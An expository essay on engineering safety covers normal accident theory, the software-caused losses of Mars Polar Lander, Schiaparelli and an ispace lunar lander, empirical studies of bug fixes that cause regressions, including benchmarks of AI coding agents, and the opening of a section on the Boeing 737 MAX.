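
The way these organisations were selected is another weakness. Roberts proposed counting an organisation as highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not. Dulac and colleagues point out that the result depends on what counts as an opportunity to fail. If every second counts, an organisation could have an accident every day and still avoid 86,399 others. They prefer to use accident rates for a given activity, and say that the rate for carrier landings is relatively high.

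In the same paper, Dulac and colleagues accept that complexity and tight coupling increase risk, but say Perrow was too pessimistic because redundancy was the only engineering remedy he considered. Engineers can also replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, remove unnecessary parts, or fit connectors that cannot go into the wrong socket. These changes often make a system simpler. Engineers don't need to foresee every accident either, since lifeboats, for example, help whatever sinks the ship. This is a strong argument against treating every safety measure as added complexity, but it is somewhat unfair to Perrow, whose encyclopedia article recommends redesigning some systems to be more linear and loosely coupled.

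### Measuring complexity and coupling

Perrow placed industries on his chart by judgement, which makes his theory hard to test. After an accident, investigators can nearly always find a connection that nobody had noticed and call the system complex. If a system stays safe, a defender of the theory can say it must have been loosely coupled. Dulac and colleagues' reply about the carriers risks this circularity, although a researcher can at least check controllers' rules for separating aircraft before an accident.

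Perrow denied that Bhopal, Chernobyl, *Challenger* and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill were true system accidents, because people had made large, avoidable mistakes. He was consistent in this, but it leaves few catastrophes as evidence for his theory. In 2000, when many computers could not handle the new date, the failures stayed isolated. Perrow found this reassuring and concluded that the theory suits single systems, such as one plant, better than the looser connections between systems.

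He also criticized accident investigators for blaming the conditions they find after an accident without looking at plants that had the same conditions but no accident. This criticism applies to his own method too, so researchers who want to test his theory must include complex, tightly coupled systems that have run safely.

Frederick Wolf tried to test normal accident theory on oil refineries. His *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001) noted how few tests there had been since 1984. His *Normal accident theory validated* (2002) studied 70 American refineries from 1993 to 1997 and found a statistically significant relationship between reliability and the resources available to a refinery, which he used as an indicator of coupling. If there were no real relationship, a result that strong would occur about 1% of the time.

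Wolf's study is better evidence than a collection of accident stories, because it did not start from accidents. But "validated" is too strong, because a refinery with more resources can also afford better training and maintenance, so high reliability theory would predict the same relationship. A sample from one industry also can't show that nuclear plants are more accident-prone than dams. A stricter test would have people rate many kinds of system from their designs, without knowing their accident records, and then compare the ratings with later accidents.

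Aviation is the hardest case for the theory. Perrow put aircraft among the complex, tightly coupled systems, yet he accepted that flying was "about as safe as anything risky can be". He could reply that inevitable accidents may still be rare. But then we learn little from knowing that an accident is inevitable, because any accident with a fixed probability will happen eventually. If a reactor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a major accident each year, 400 reactors running for 25 years have a 63% chance of at least one. If the annual chance is 1 in a million, that falls to 1%. Both accidents are inevitable in the long run, but a government might accept only the second risk, and we can't work out from the theory which figure is right.

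Perrow pointed out that a clean record can also mislead. After a gas leak killed thousands at Bhopal, the US government counted 17 releases in 20 years that could have been as deadly. These hazards did not lead to the same loss because other conditions, such as the wind or the number of people nearby, were different.

### Redesign or abandonment

Perrow and supporters of the system-theoretic view agree on more than their reputations suggest. Both would remove needless connections before adding alarms. Perrow gave the example of spent-fuel pools placed on top of nuclear reactors, though there is no engineering need to put them there. The planned software for the LEAP-1B is meant to guard against the side effects of another safeguard, and both would probably be wary of it until somebody had asked what happens if it closes the valve at the wrong time.

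They disagree about the systems that remain dangerous after such changes. Leveson's STAMP treats accidents as failures of control, so the remedy is better constraints, feedback and design. Dulac and colleagues say simpler, less tightly coupled designs can usually achieve the same basic goals. Perrow thought some processes need complexity to work, and that owners will resist giving up the efficiency that tight coupling brings. He mentioned Canadian reactors that were reportedly safer than American ones but far less efficient. He would scale back or shut down a system if an accident could kill hundreds of people at once and redesign is impossible or nobody will pay for it.

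Engineers can settle part of this disagreement by trying to build the simpler system and measuring what it costs, but they can't measure the risk from interactions nobody has thought of. Dulac and colleagues accept that analysts will miss some accident scenarios, and they leave it to society as a whole to decide how much risk is acceptable. Perrow argued that when the worst case is bad enough, the people who would suffer it should not have to depend on analysts having found everything important.

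## Can every part meet its requirements and the system still fail? Mars Polar Lander

Analysts had identified the hazard that probably destroyed Mars Polar Lander before NASA lost the spacecraft. Lockheed Martin Astronautics built it, and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) managed the project. On 3 December 1999 controllers lost its signal on schedule, as it turned to enter the Martian atmosphere, and never heard from it again. A review board concluded in JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) that the lander's engines had probably shut down too early. The shutdown software did what its specification required. The case therefore bears on the first question on which the four views disagree, whether a system is safe once every part meets its requirements.

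### The last minute of the descent

The lander unfolded its three legs about 1,500 metres above the ground, while still hanging from its parachute. Each leg had a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the surface. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown or they might tip the lander over, so the software would shut them down as soon as any one leg's sensor detected contact.

Unfolding a leg jolted it, and the jolt could make the sensor signal contact for a few milliseconds. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds, took two contact readings in a row as a touchdown, and stored the result. About a minute later, when the radar detected an altitude of 40 metres, the software began to act on the stored result and shut down the engines. The lander was then falling at about 13 metres per second. With Martian gravity at about 3.7 metres per second squared, it would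 have hit the ground at

√(13² + 2 × 3.7 × 40) ≈ 22 metres per second,

or about 80 km/h. The intended landing speed was 2.4 metres per second.

A false signal must last at least 10 milliseconds to cover two readings, and it always covers two if it lasts 20 milliseconds or more. If its timing is random, a 12-millisecond signal covers two readings about a fifth of the time. Since any one leg could stop the engines, three such signals would cause a false touchdown about half the time. Requiring two legs to agree would have lowered that risk, but the engines would have kept firing after the first leg touched the ground.

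### The missing line

In simplified form, the software did this for each leg:

```
at the start:
    touched = FALSE;  healthy = TRUE;  enabled = FALSE

every 10 milliseconds:
    previous = current
    current  = sensor reading
    touched  = FALSE                  <-- missing from Mars Polar Lander
    if previous and current both show contact:
        touched = TRUE
    if touched and healthy and enabled:
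        shut down the engines

once, at 40 metres:
    if previous and current both show contact:
        healthy = FALSE
    enabled = TRUE
```

Engineers added the missing line to the software for a lander planned for 2001. The line keeps "touched" true only while the two latest readings both show contact. Without it, a single false touchdown indication stays in memory for the rest of the descent.

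The check at 40 metres was a safeguard against a sensor stuck in the "contact" position. When engineers tested the software with a stuck sensor, it correctly ignored that sensor and used the others. But after a brief false signal, the sensor was reading correctly again by 40 metres, so it passed the check. The error remained in the stored value, which the software never checked.

### How the requirement disappeared

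In September 1996 the project's engineers wrote system-level requirements for touchdown sensing. The computer was to read the sensors 100 times a second, starting before the lander entered the atmosphere. They chose the early start because sudden changes in the processor's workload had caused problems on other missions. In the next sentence of the requirements, they barred the computer from using the sensor data until the lander was 12 metres above the surface, a figure they later raised to 40.

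Engineers left that sentence out when they turned these requirements into a software specification. The programmers therefore had an instruction to start reading the sensors early, but none to ignore readings taken above 40 metres.

Even the full sentence might not have saved the lander. It was meant to guard against failed sensors and false signals, but it mentioned neither. A programmer could reasonably have thought that storing a result early and acting on it later complied with it. A better requirement would have been "a contact signal received above 40 metres must not affect the decision to shut down the engines", because it describes the danger and suggests a test.

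Starting the readings early was a fix for the processor alone, and it would have been harmless if the software had cleared the stored value. Failing to clear the value would also have been harmless if the readings had started at 40 metres, because the legs would already have stopped moving. Together the two choices lost one lander, and either alone would have lost none, so their interaction, counted in lost landers, is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1.

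Like the chemical reactor's software in Leveson's example, the lander's software met its specification. But in the lander's case, the specification left out a sentence that the engineers had already written into the system's requirements. Supporters of the decomposition view can therefore fairly say that the work could be divided and the engineers divided it badly.

### Why the tests missed it

The project had the information it needed two and a half years before the landing. On 16 June 1997 engineers unfolded a leg in a component test and recorded the false signal, but did not recognise its importance. Two weeks later the programmers went through the touchdown code line by line with reviewers, but the engineer responsible for the sensors, who would probably have known about the signal, was not there. The programmers' own tests covered only the requirements in their specification, so no test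 covered the missing one.

On 4 June 1998 engineers unfolded the legs of the actual spacecraft with the touchdown software running. No sensor signals reached the software, because an error in a drawing had led to incorrect wiring. The engineers discovered the mistake when technicians pushed up on the footpads and the software registered nothing. They corrected the wiring, and the technicians pushed again and got the right response. This showed that the software could detect a real touchdown, but nobody repeated the leg deployment, which might have shown that it could also register a false one.

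Investigators later found a similar gap in the software for switching to a backup radio receiver. After landing, the software could switch receivers only if the lander had already received a command. If the main receiver had failed during the descent, no command could arrive, so this software would not have switched to the backup. The project's tests missed this because the testers always sent the simulated lander a command first. A separate routine would have switched receivers a few days later in most cases, so this fault alone would probably not have ended the mission.

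JPL had one more chance to catch the problem before the landing. NASA had lost a sister spacecraft, Mars Climate Orbiter, that September, and in response JPL had more than 50 senior experts draw up a fault tree for the landing. They listed a premature signal from the touchdown sensors as a possible cause of failure. Lockheed Martin then described how it had designed and tested the software, which left the experts with no concerns. Their final report is dated two days before the landing.

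A mistake during a test on the 2001 lander finally exposed the flaw. An engineer pressed the touchdown button too early, noticed and let go, but the engine shutdown command still came, long before the simulated landing.

### How strong the evidence is

The lander sent no data during its descent. The project had decided to spend money only on things that directly contributed to a safe landing, which ruled out a transmitter for the descent. JPL called this "a defensible project decision, but an indefensible programmatic one", because later missions could learn so little from the loss. Searches of orbital photographs found no conclusive trace of the lander.

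The finding therefore rests on ground tests. Engineers had unfolded the legs of a development model many times, but suspected that wear had changed its behaviour, so they used the 2001 lander instead, in a vacuum chamber at Martian temperatures. The false signals on the three legs lasted 12, 26.5 and 7.3 milliseconds in the first test, and 16, 12 and 25 milliseconds in the second. The signals in either test would have caused a premature shutdown.

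The board considered 33 possible failures and judged seven plausible, meaning it could not rule them out. The seven included the early shutdown, ground too rough to land on, a heatshield damaged by a micrometeoroid, and a loss of control as fuel moved between the tanks. The board still had "little doubt" about the probable cause.

If the lander was still under control at 40 metres, this flaw almost certainly destroyed it, but nobody knows whether it got that far. Either way, the flaw was in the software, and every review and test before the landing had missed it.

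### Schiaparelli and the ispace lander

The European Space Agency (ESA) had much better evidence when it lost its Schiaparelli module at Mars on 19 October 2016, because the module transmitted data during most of its descent. ESA's engineers also reproduced the module's behaviour in computer simulations. In *EXOMARS 2016*, the agency's inspector general, Tolker-Nielsen (2017), traced the loss to the moment the parachute opened at about twice the speed of sound.

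The module swung faster than its rotation sensor could measure, so the sensor raised a flag showing it had reached its limit. While the flag was up, the software calculated the module's orientation as if it were turning steadily at the maximum rate. Engineers expected the flag to last 15 milliseconds, but it lasted much longer. At 150 degrees per second, 15 milliseconds would add an error of about 2 degrees, while a full second would add 150. The actual error reached about 165 degrees, so the software calculated that the module was almost upside down.

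The radar was measuring the distance to the ground correctly. The software calculated altitude by multiplying that distance by the cosine of the module's estimated angle from the vertical. The estimated angle was 165 degrees, which has a cosine of about −0.97, so 3.7 km became roughly −3.6 km. Because the calculated altitude was below ground, the software released the parachute, fired the engines for three seconds and switched them off. The module fell about 3.7 km and hit the ground at around 150 metres per second.

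Tolker-Nielsen reported that the software "performed as expected". If the flag had lasted 15 milliseconds, the landing would probably have succeeded, and engineers would probably never have discovered the other weaknesses. One was a simulation that greatly underestimated how violently the parachute could shake the module, even though NASA's wind-tunnel tests and previous flights indicated that engineers should expect such motion.

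In April 2023 the Japanese company ispace lost a lunar lander because of a safeguard. The lander's software compared each altitude reading with its own estimate and discarded any that differed too much, in case the altimeter had failed. As the lander crossed the rim of a crater, the measured altitude jumped by about 3 km. Mehta explained in *Moon Monday #129* that the reading was correct, because the ground had dropped away. The software discarded it and the readings that followed.

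According to ispace (2023), the lander had slowed to less than 1 metre per second when its estimated altitude reached zero, but it was still about 5 km up. At that speed it would have needed more than 80 minutes to reach the ground. It ran out of fuel and fell. The company had changed the landing site after its critical design review in February 2021, and its simulations did not adequately represent the terrain on the way to the new one.

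| Lander | State according to the software | Actual state | Correct information on board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars Polar Lander (probable) | On the ground | 40 metres up | Radar altitude and current leg-sensor readings |
| Schiaparelli | Below the ground | About 3.7 km up | Radar distance |
| ispace | On the ground | About 5 km up | Altimeter reading |

Each lander carried the information that could have saved it, so an obvious remedy is more cross-checks. Tolker-Nielsen recommended several, including checks that altitude isn't negative and doesn't drop from 3.7 km to below zero in one second. Either would have caught Schiaparelli's error. But a rule against sudden altitude changes is close to the filter that led to the ispace lander's crash.

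Schiaparelli also had a cross-check, which correctly detected that the radar and the rotation sensor disagreed. Its designers had assumed that any disagreement would be due to a radar error. Because the module couldn't land without radar, the software went back to using it after five seconds, but never checked whether the estimated angle was wrong. The ispace designers also assumed that the altitude sensor would be the one to fail. Comparing two measurements can show that one is wrong, but the designers must still decide which one the lander should use, and that decision needs as much testing as the original software.

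### How each view explains the losses

Supporters of the decomposition view would say that an interface was incomplete in every case. Mars Polar Lander's software relied on the sensors to signal contact only when there was contact. Schiaparelli's relied on a flag lasting 15 milliseconds, and ispace's on terrain that stayed close to the planned profile. If engineers had written these assumptions down, someone could have checked them against the leg tests, the supplier's sensor and the new route. In assume-guarantee reasoning, changing the route would have been a reason to recheck the filter.

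People who hold the interaction-management view would point to the June 1998 test, which combined the legs with the software, as they think engineers should do to look for interactions. The wiring was wrong, and a repeat with the correct wiring might well have exposed the flaw. JPL recommended rerunning any important test spoiled by a configuration error. This supports the interaction-management view, though it also shows how easily a project can believe it has done a combined test when it hasn't.

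In the system-theoretic view, the software's process model was wrong, and investigators should ask why the people around the software did not correct that model. The control structure around Mars Polar Lander was short of people and money. About ten people at JPL oversaw the project. Much of Lockheed Martin's development staff worked 60 hours a week for long periods, and a few worked 80. Many key areas each depended on one person, and JPL concluded that communication between groups had broken down. The project had about half the money that NASA had spent on the earlier Mars Pathfinder lander. The Los Angeles Times article *Panel Faults NASA's Mars Missions* reported that an outside panel estimated the failed Mars missions were underfunded by about 30%.

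Perrow classed space missions as complex and tightly coupled, and this descent fits. The false signal and the shutdown were about a minute apart, and nobody on Earth could intervene. The early sampling and the check for stuck sensors were also safeguards. But the accident only weakly supports the normal-accident view, because one extra line of code would have removed the flaw without making the lander noticeably more complicated. Perrow also excluded accidents caused by large, avoidable mistakes, and failing to repeat the deployment test was arguably one of those.

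### Do the explanations lead to different actions?

The two explanations hardly differ on how to fix this particular flaw, since everyone would add the missing line to the software specification. The board thought that a unit test would have caught the problem if the specification had required protection from the false signals. It also thought that the sensor engineer could have warned the programmers by attending their reviews. Either a complete requirement or better communication would probably have saved the lander, so we can't tell from the loss which explanation is better. The board recommended both kinds of change.

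The choice between these views matters when a project can't afford to act on both. A manager who accepts the decomposition view would pay to trace every system requirement down to the software and test each one. One who accepts the system-theoretic view would start by hiring enough people to check one another's work and by making sure that surprising test results reach everyone they affect.

The two explanations also lead us to expect different things in the rest of the project. If the missing sentence was an isolated slip, the rest of the lander should have been sound, but the board found several design weaknesses that could each have ended the mission, including a heating problem in the fuel system that went unnoticed until after launch. NASA had also lost Mars Climate Orbiter, from the same development project, ten weeks earlier. Warwick, writing in *Flight International*, reported an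 independent assessment that compared these failures with successful missions. Mars Global Surveyor and Pathfinder had experienced managers and adequate margins, both of which the two lost spacecraft lacked. Deep Space 1 began with the same problems as the lost spacecraft, but senior managers helped, and the project cut its goals and delayed its launch.

This favours the system-theoretic explanation of why the project had so many flaws. Schiaparelli's history also supports it, since Tolker-Nielsen reported that a constant shortage of money and pressure to meet the launch date had encouraged shortcuts in how the module handled faults. However, this evidence comes from comparing a few missions, and the people comparing them already knew which ones had failed. More staff would not have been enough either. The 50 experts who reviewed the landing had the right hazard on their list, but they had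 a description to rely on instead of a test result.

Space agencies could get better evidence from flaws they discovered late in many projects, including successful ones. Reviewers who did not know a project's budget or outcome would sort its flaws into those where engineers lost a correct system-level requirement while breaking it down into lower-level ones, and those where nobody had written a requirement. Tracing requirements can catch only the first group. If most flaws belonged there, and well-staffed projects had just as many as overworked ones, the decomposition remedy would be the better use of money. Mars Polar Lander's flaw belongs mostly to the first group. Schiaparelli's belongs mostly to the second, because its engineers had not considered that the rotation sensor might reach its limit and so had written no requirement for it.

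## How often do bug fixes introduce new defects?

Adding the missing line to Mars Polar Lander's software would have been an ordinary bug fix, and some bug fixes introduce new mistakes. If harmful fixes are rare, engineers can mostly fix parts one at a time, as supporters of the decomposition view expect, but if they are routine, someone has to check the whole system after every fix. Software is a good place to measure how often fixes cause harm, because programmers record each change and can often trace a new bug to the change that caused it.

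*How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues, 2011) examined bug fixes in four large operating systems: Linux, OpenSolaris, FreeBSD and a commercial system developed over 12 years. Of the sampled fixes for bugs found after release, at least 14.8% to 24.4% were incorrect and had affected users. Almost half of the mistakes were serious enough to cause crashes, hangs, corrupted data or security problems, according to *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011), a summary for programmers.

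Concurrency bugs, which arise when several tasks run at the same time, were the hardest to fix, and 39% of those fixes were wrong. Suppose two tasks each read a bank balance of £100, add £10 and write back £110, so one deposit is lost. A programmer adds a lock, which makes one task wait until the other finishes. But if the tasks also use other locks, each can end up holding a lock that the other needs, and both wait forever. A fix like this can also expose a bug that the old timing had hidden, just as the new thermostat sensor exposed the mistake in the controller.

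Programmers who had never touched the relevant files wrote 27% of the incorrect fixes. This suggests that unfamiliarity is a cause but doesn't establish it, because such programmers might have written 27% of the correct fixes too. *Incorrect bug fixes* also cites deadlines and narrow attention as causes, since the programmer concentrates on the bug and the testers check that it has gone.

### Fixes that miss cases and fixes that break things

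An incorrect fix may leave some of the original bug in place, or it may cause a regression by breaking something that used to work. The figures from Yin and colleagues include both kinds of mistake, so they overstate how often fixes introduce new defects.

*Has the Bug Really Been Fixed?*, by Gu, Barr and colleagues, defines two ways a bug fix can fail. Let T be all the inputs that trigger a bug, H the inputs in T that the fixed program handles correctly, and D the inputs outside T that it now handles incorrectly. H measures the fix's *coverage* and D measures its *disruption*. A perfect fix has H = T and an empty D.

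One example comes from Rhino, a program that runs JavaScript. Rhino lacked a feature for handling calls to functions that don't exist. The programmer's first version had incomplete coverage because it left out one kind of call, which the programmer had "no idea what to do" about, according to a comment in the code. The next version covered every case but was disruptive because it failed Rhino's existing tests. The third version worked. The patch was under 100 lines long and took three months.

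Li and Paxson studied more than 4,000 security fixes from 682 open-source projects and estimated that about 7% were incomplete and 5% caused regressions, according to Beale (2026) in *Security Fix Dynamics*. Security fixes tend to be smaller than other fixes, so the regression rate may be higher for bug fixes in general. The software consultant Capers Jones estimated that about 7% of repairs add a new defect, and more than 20% do in very complex, badly structured programs.

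Comparing these figures requires care because researchers use the same terms differently. In *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call a fix incomplete even when the problem is that it introduces a new defect. None of these figures also separates fixes that were wrong in themselves from sound fixes that caused a defect only in combination with another change. Separating them would require testing each fix with and without the other change.

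An incomplete fix can do harm even if it breaks nothing, because people stop worrying about a bug they think is gone. It's FOSS's *Linux Kernel Bugs Hide for 2+ Years on Average* describes an example in netfilter, the part of Linux that filters network traffic. Programmers fixed a flaw there in 2024, but a security researcher found a way around the fix a year later.

### When each fix causes the next bug

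A programmer changed the Linux driver for Intel graphics chips to set up a memory table correctly despite faulty firmware. The change made computers crash when they used table entries that didn't exist. Another programmer's fix kept the driver within the valid part of the table on two chipsets, but left it unable to determine the table's size on a different chipset, the i830. The fix for the i830 caused another regression, which required one more fix. The driver's main developer, Daniel Vetter, said he wanted to avoid "a regression fix for a regression fix for a regression fix". The last repair came 290 days after the first crash report.

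In *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux*, Xiao, Zheng and colleagues examined 1,579 regressions and found 60 fixes that each cured one regression and caused another, about 4% of the 1,542 fixes in their data. The true share is probably higher, because they could not trace every bug to its cause. The 60 fixes formed 100 overlapping chains involving 133 bugs. Ninety-five chains linked two bugs, and five, including the graphics case, linked three. In the Linux version where the researchers compared repair times, a bug on a chain took 2.4 times as long to fix as an isolated regression.

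In 83 of the 100 chains, all the bugs were in one subsystem, such as the device drivers. That favours the decomposition view, because the team responsible for a subsystem could in principle have caught most of the bugs itself. But a team might still miss them, as the graphics case shows, because the driver had to work on many chipsets and a programmer with one computer can test only one.

A simple sum shows how much extra work such chains create. Suppose each fix creates a new defect with probability *p*, and somebody then fixes that defect too. A hundred defects need 100 fixes, which create 100*p* defects, whose fixes create 100*p*² more, and so on:

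100 + 100*p* + 100*p*² + … = 100/(1 − *p*).

| Probability that a fix creates a new defect | Fixes needed for 100 defects |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 105 |
| 0.2 | 125 |
| 0.5 | 200 |
| 0.9 | 1,000 |
| 0.99 | 10,000 |

If the average fix creates one new defect (*p* = 1), the work never ends, and if it creates more than one, the number of defects grows as programmers keep fixing them.

A team can fall behind at much lower values of *p*. Suppose it can make 100 fixes a month and users report 90 defects a month. At *p* = 0.05, the team needs to make about 95 fixes a month and can keep up. At *p* = 0.2, it needs to make about 113, so unfixed defects accumulate even though each fix still removes more defects than it adds on average. If the team then hurries, *p* will probably rise.

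Linux programmers are well below that level on average. Beale counted later fixes that programmers had labeled as correcting an earlier fix. The 71,206 fixes made between 2018 and 2023 averaged 0.076 such follow-ups each within two years. At that rate, resolving 100 defects would take about 108 fixes, including the follow-ups. The count covers corrections to incomplete fixes as well as to fixes that broke something else, but it omits follow-ups that programmers failed to label.

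The rate of follow-up fixes varies greatly with the size of the original fix. Among Linux fixes made between 2014 and 2024, those that changed one or two lines averaged 0.023 follow-ups within two years, while those that changed 161 to 320 lines averaged 0.574. Even big fixes are unlikely to lead to long chains of further fixes, because follow-ups are usually small. Beale found that follow-ups to security fixes typically changed seven lines, the same as other security fixes. If 100 big fixes need 57 follow-ups, and each follow-up needs further fixes at the average rate, the total is about 162 fixes, including the original 100.

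In Beale's figures, a fix twice as long has about 1.6 times as many follow-ups, so two half-length fixes would have more in total than one full-length fix. The figures therefore don't support splitting a big fix into smaller ones to make it safer. The relationship between length and follow-ups is only a correlation, though, because reviewers may examine long fixes more carefully.

### Defects that are better left alone

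Some defects do more harm than others, which a simple count doesn't reflect. In 1984 Edward Adams of IBM asked whether customers gain from *preventive* fixing, which means installing fixes for problems they haven't yet had. He modelled each defect as causing failures at random, at its own average rate, and allowed for the new defects that fixes would introduce. He found that most of the benefit of preventive fixing came from a small number of defects that caused frequent failures and were found early in the software's life. For most defects found later, he thought the typical customer would do better with *corrective* fixing, which means installing a fix only after the problem occurs.

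Let *r* be the number of failures a year that the defect would cause on one customer's machine, and *n* the number that a new defect would cause if the fix introduced one. Installing the fix reduces failures only if

*r* > *p* × *n*.

Suppose a known defect would crash a customer's machine once in 1,000 years, and the fix has a 5% chance of introducing a defect that crashes it once a year. On average, the fix would prevent 0.001 crashes a year and cause 0.05, or 50 times as many. If the known defect already crashes the machine every month, the fix would prevent 12 crashes a year and is clearly worth installing. IBM's *Planning your fix management strategy* still includes questions for customers about whether they use corrective or preventive maintenance and what an unexpected outage would cost them.

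Adams's reasoning doesn't carry over to security flaws, because attackers can deliberately trigger a defect that ordinary use would reach once in 1,000 years. Publishing a fix may also raise *r* for customers who wait to install it, since attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw.

### Coding agents that break their own work

AI agents now make many of the changes that programmers used to make, and researchers can run the same agent on the same code repeatedly. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) turned each of 280 stretches of development history from 140 Python projects into a series of 20 requests. Ten agents each worked through every series, starting each request in a new conversation but building on the code from their earlier requests. They got no feedback on whether their work was correct. Hidden tests checked the new behaviour and everything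 that had worked before.

On average, the agents finished 51% of the series with every test passing. An AI model that labelled the causes of failures attributed 44% of first failures, 19% of later ones and 28% of the total to regressions. After another model re-ran the doubtful cases, these figures rose to 48%, 23% and 31%. Such labels are rough, since two models agreed on only 55% of cases in an earlier check. But the tests alone give a similar total, as 1,403 of the 4,787 failed requests (29%) broke a test that had been passing.

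Those 1,403 regressions came from 55,545 requests, a rate of about 2.5% per request. About 35% of 20-request series contained at least one regression, compared with the 40% expected if regressions occurred independently. A project can therefore have frequent regressions even though nearly every change is harmless. These requests asked for new or altered behaviour rather than bug fixes, so the 2.5% is not directly comparable with the rates for Linux.

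In 89% of the regressions where an old test failed, the agent had broken something it had built for an earlier request. For example, GPT-5.6 redesigned code that it had written itself a few requests earlier. It had seen in the project's history that the code was recent, and treated it as having no established behaviour to preserve. An agent that starts each request in a fresh conversation is always like the programmers who had never seen the files they were fixing.

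The agents were almost as likely to fail a request when their own tests had just passed (8.3%) as they were overall (8.6%). Telling them only "verification failed" and giving them one chance to repair the work raised the share of completed series from 51% to 59%. It also raised the share of series with a regression by 3 to 9 percentage points, so some of the repairs introduced new defects.

Better agents introduce fewer new defects. Claude Opus 5.5 broke a passing test in 23% of its attempts at a series, compared with 42% for the older Opus 4.8. *Beyond Accuracy* (Nashid, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern for 404 bugs that each needed edits in several places. The strongest agents reduced the number of failing tests on average, while weaker ones often added new failures.

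### Checking a fix before everyone has it

The standard precaution is *regression testing*, in which programmers save their tests and rerun them all after each change. This is how Rhino's developers caught the disruptive version of their fix. The method misses defects in any behaviour that no test covers. About three quarters of the bugs on the Linux chains were mistakes in particular functions, such as support for one device, and Xiao and colleagues blamed a lack of tests covering the changed code.

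Regression tests also tend to miss bugs that depend on timing. *An Empirical Study of Fault Triggers in the Linux Operating System* (Xiao, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes bugs that reappear whenever someone repeats the same steps from "Mandelbugs", which are hard to reproduce because their triggers are complex. If a bug appears in one run out of 1,000, a programmer would have to run the right test about 3,000 times for a 95% chance of seeing it.

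Large projects may have too many tests to run after every edit. *Change-impact analysis* traces which parts of the software depend on the edited part and selects the tests that cover them. *TDAD* (Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026) describes such a tool for coding agents. The tool reads a project's files, records which functions call one another and which tests exercise them, and lists the tests for the agent to run before it submits a change.

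In one experiment, a small model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, worked on 100 real software issues. Without help, the agent's patches broke 6.08% of the tests that had been passing. When the agent was given a list of the relevant existing tests, its patches broke 1.82%. When it was instead told to write tests first, without being told which existing tests were relevant, they broke 9.94%.

These averages depend on a few very bad patches. On one issue, the unaided agent broke all 322 tests and the agent with the list broke 12. On another, the unaided agent broke all 80 and the agent with the list submitted no patch. Those two issues account for 390 of the 407 broken tests that the list seemed to prevent. Three issues account for 603 of the 799 tests that the agent broke when instructed to write tests first. The share of patches that broke at least one test was no lower with the list (25 of 74) than without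 it (26 of 86). Impact analysis may help to prevent the worst patches, but this experiment provides little evidence that it makes regressions less frequent.

The method also can't find connections that the code doesn't show. A map of function calls would not show that two programs compete for the same memory, or that a chipset reports its table size in an unusual way. Engineers who analyse aircraft have the same difficulty with heat and leaking fluid.

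A company can use a *staged release* to look for defects that its tests missed. It sends the new version to a small share of users, watches for trouble, and continues only if there is none. Suppose a company has a million machines and starts with 10,000 of them, and a new defect crashes an average of one machine in 10,000 each day. The chance that no machine has crashed is 37% after one day and 5% after three. Updating every machine at once would cause about 100 crashes on the first day.

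A staged release works only if the first group resembles the rest. It will miss a defect that affects hardware nobody in the first group owns, takes months to appear, or occurs only when all million machines contact a server at once. It also leaves most users with the old flaw while the company waits.

### The surge of patches in 2026

That delay became a bigger problem in 2026, when AI tools began finding old flaws in large numbers. According to Beale, Linux programmers had been fixing about 3,000 catalogued vulnerabilities a year, but they fixed 8,283 in the first eleven months of 2026. In July, people on a security mailing list were discussing a set of 432 vulnerabilities. *Re: 432 Linux kernel CVEs* (Alsawaf, 2026) quotes one participant, Jan Schaumann, as writing that it was no longer feasible to rank individual changes by importance.

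By the third quarter, Linux code more than six months old was receiving fixes at about three times the normal rate for its age. The rate rose about as much for ordinary code as for code from earlier fixes, which suggests that people had become better at finding old mistakes rather than worse at fixing them. Earlier studies therefore probably undercounted bad fixes, because nobody had noticed some of the damage. Beale calculated that if the higher rate lasted, there would be about 0.17 follow-up fixes per fix over five years, nearly double the previous level. At that level, fixing 100 defects would take about 120 fixes, including follow-ups.

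Most software should still improve under that much patching, because the average fix removes one defect and adds far fewer than one. Code also becomes more stable with age. In 2025, Linux fixes less than a month old received follow-ups at a rate of 275 a year per 1,000 fixes, while those between one and three years old received about 10. Part of that drop came from people no longer examining old code, since the rate for the older group rose to 31 in the middle of 2026. That was still only about a ninth of the 2025 rate for fixes less than a month old.

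One bad patch can shut down an organisation even when the total number of defects is falling. In November 2026, a series of outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency. The Associated Press reported, in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, that the director of national intelligence attributed the agency's outage to the rush to patch flaws found by AI. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them. One official's explanation is limited evidence, but it fits the earlier finding that programmers make more mistakes when they have too little time to test.

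An organisation with an urgent security patch has to weigh the risk that the patch introduces a new defect against the risk of attack. If it expects attackers to exploit the flaw within a day, a three-day trial on 1% of its machines leaves the other 99% exposed for too long. It could shorten the trial to a few hours and make sure it can restore the old version quickly. The shorter trial would catch patches that crash machines immediately, but probably not ones like the i830 fix, whose fault appeared only on particular hardware.

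## Does reviewing each change catch what the changes do together? The Boeing 737 MAX

A programmer who edits one function has to decide which old tests to rerun, and a regulator makes a similar decision when a manufacturer alters an aircraft. When the FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017, it treated the aircraft as another version of the 737, which dates from 1967, instead of reviewing the whole design from scratch. This is normal under the *Changed Product Rule*. The manufacturer must show that the areas it has changed, and any other areas those changes affect, meet the applicable standards, but it doesn't have to reassess the rest.

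The rule saves a lot of work, but it depends on engineers knowing which areas a change affects. Two 737 MAXs crashed within five months and killed 346 people. Regulators who later examined the approval found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule.

### From larger engines to new software

Boeing gave the MAX larger engines, the LEAP-1B, to save fuel. According to FAA (2020), they sit higher and further forward than the engines on the previous version, the 737 NG. This changed how the aircraft handled at a high *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If that angle gets too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. Regulations require the control column to resist with a certain force as the pilot pulls back towards a stall, and with the new engines the column resisted too little.

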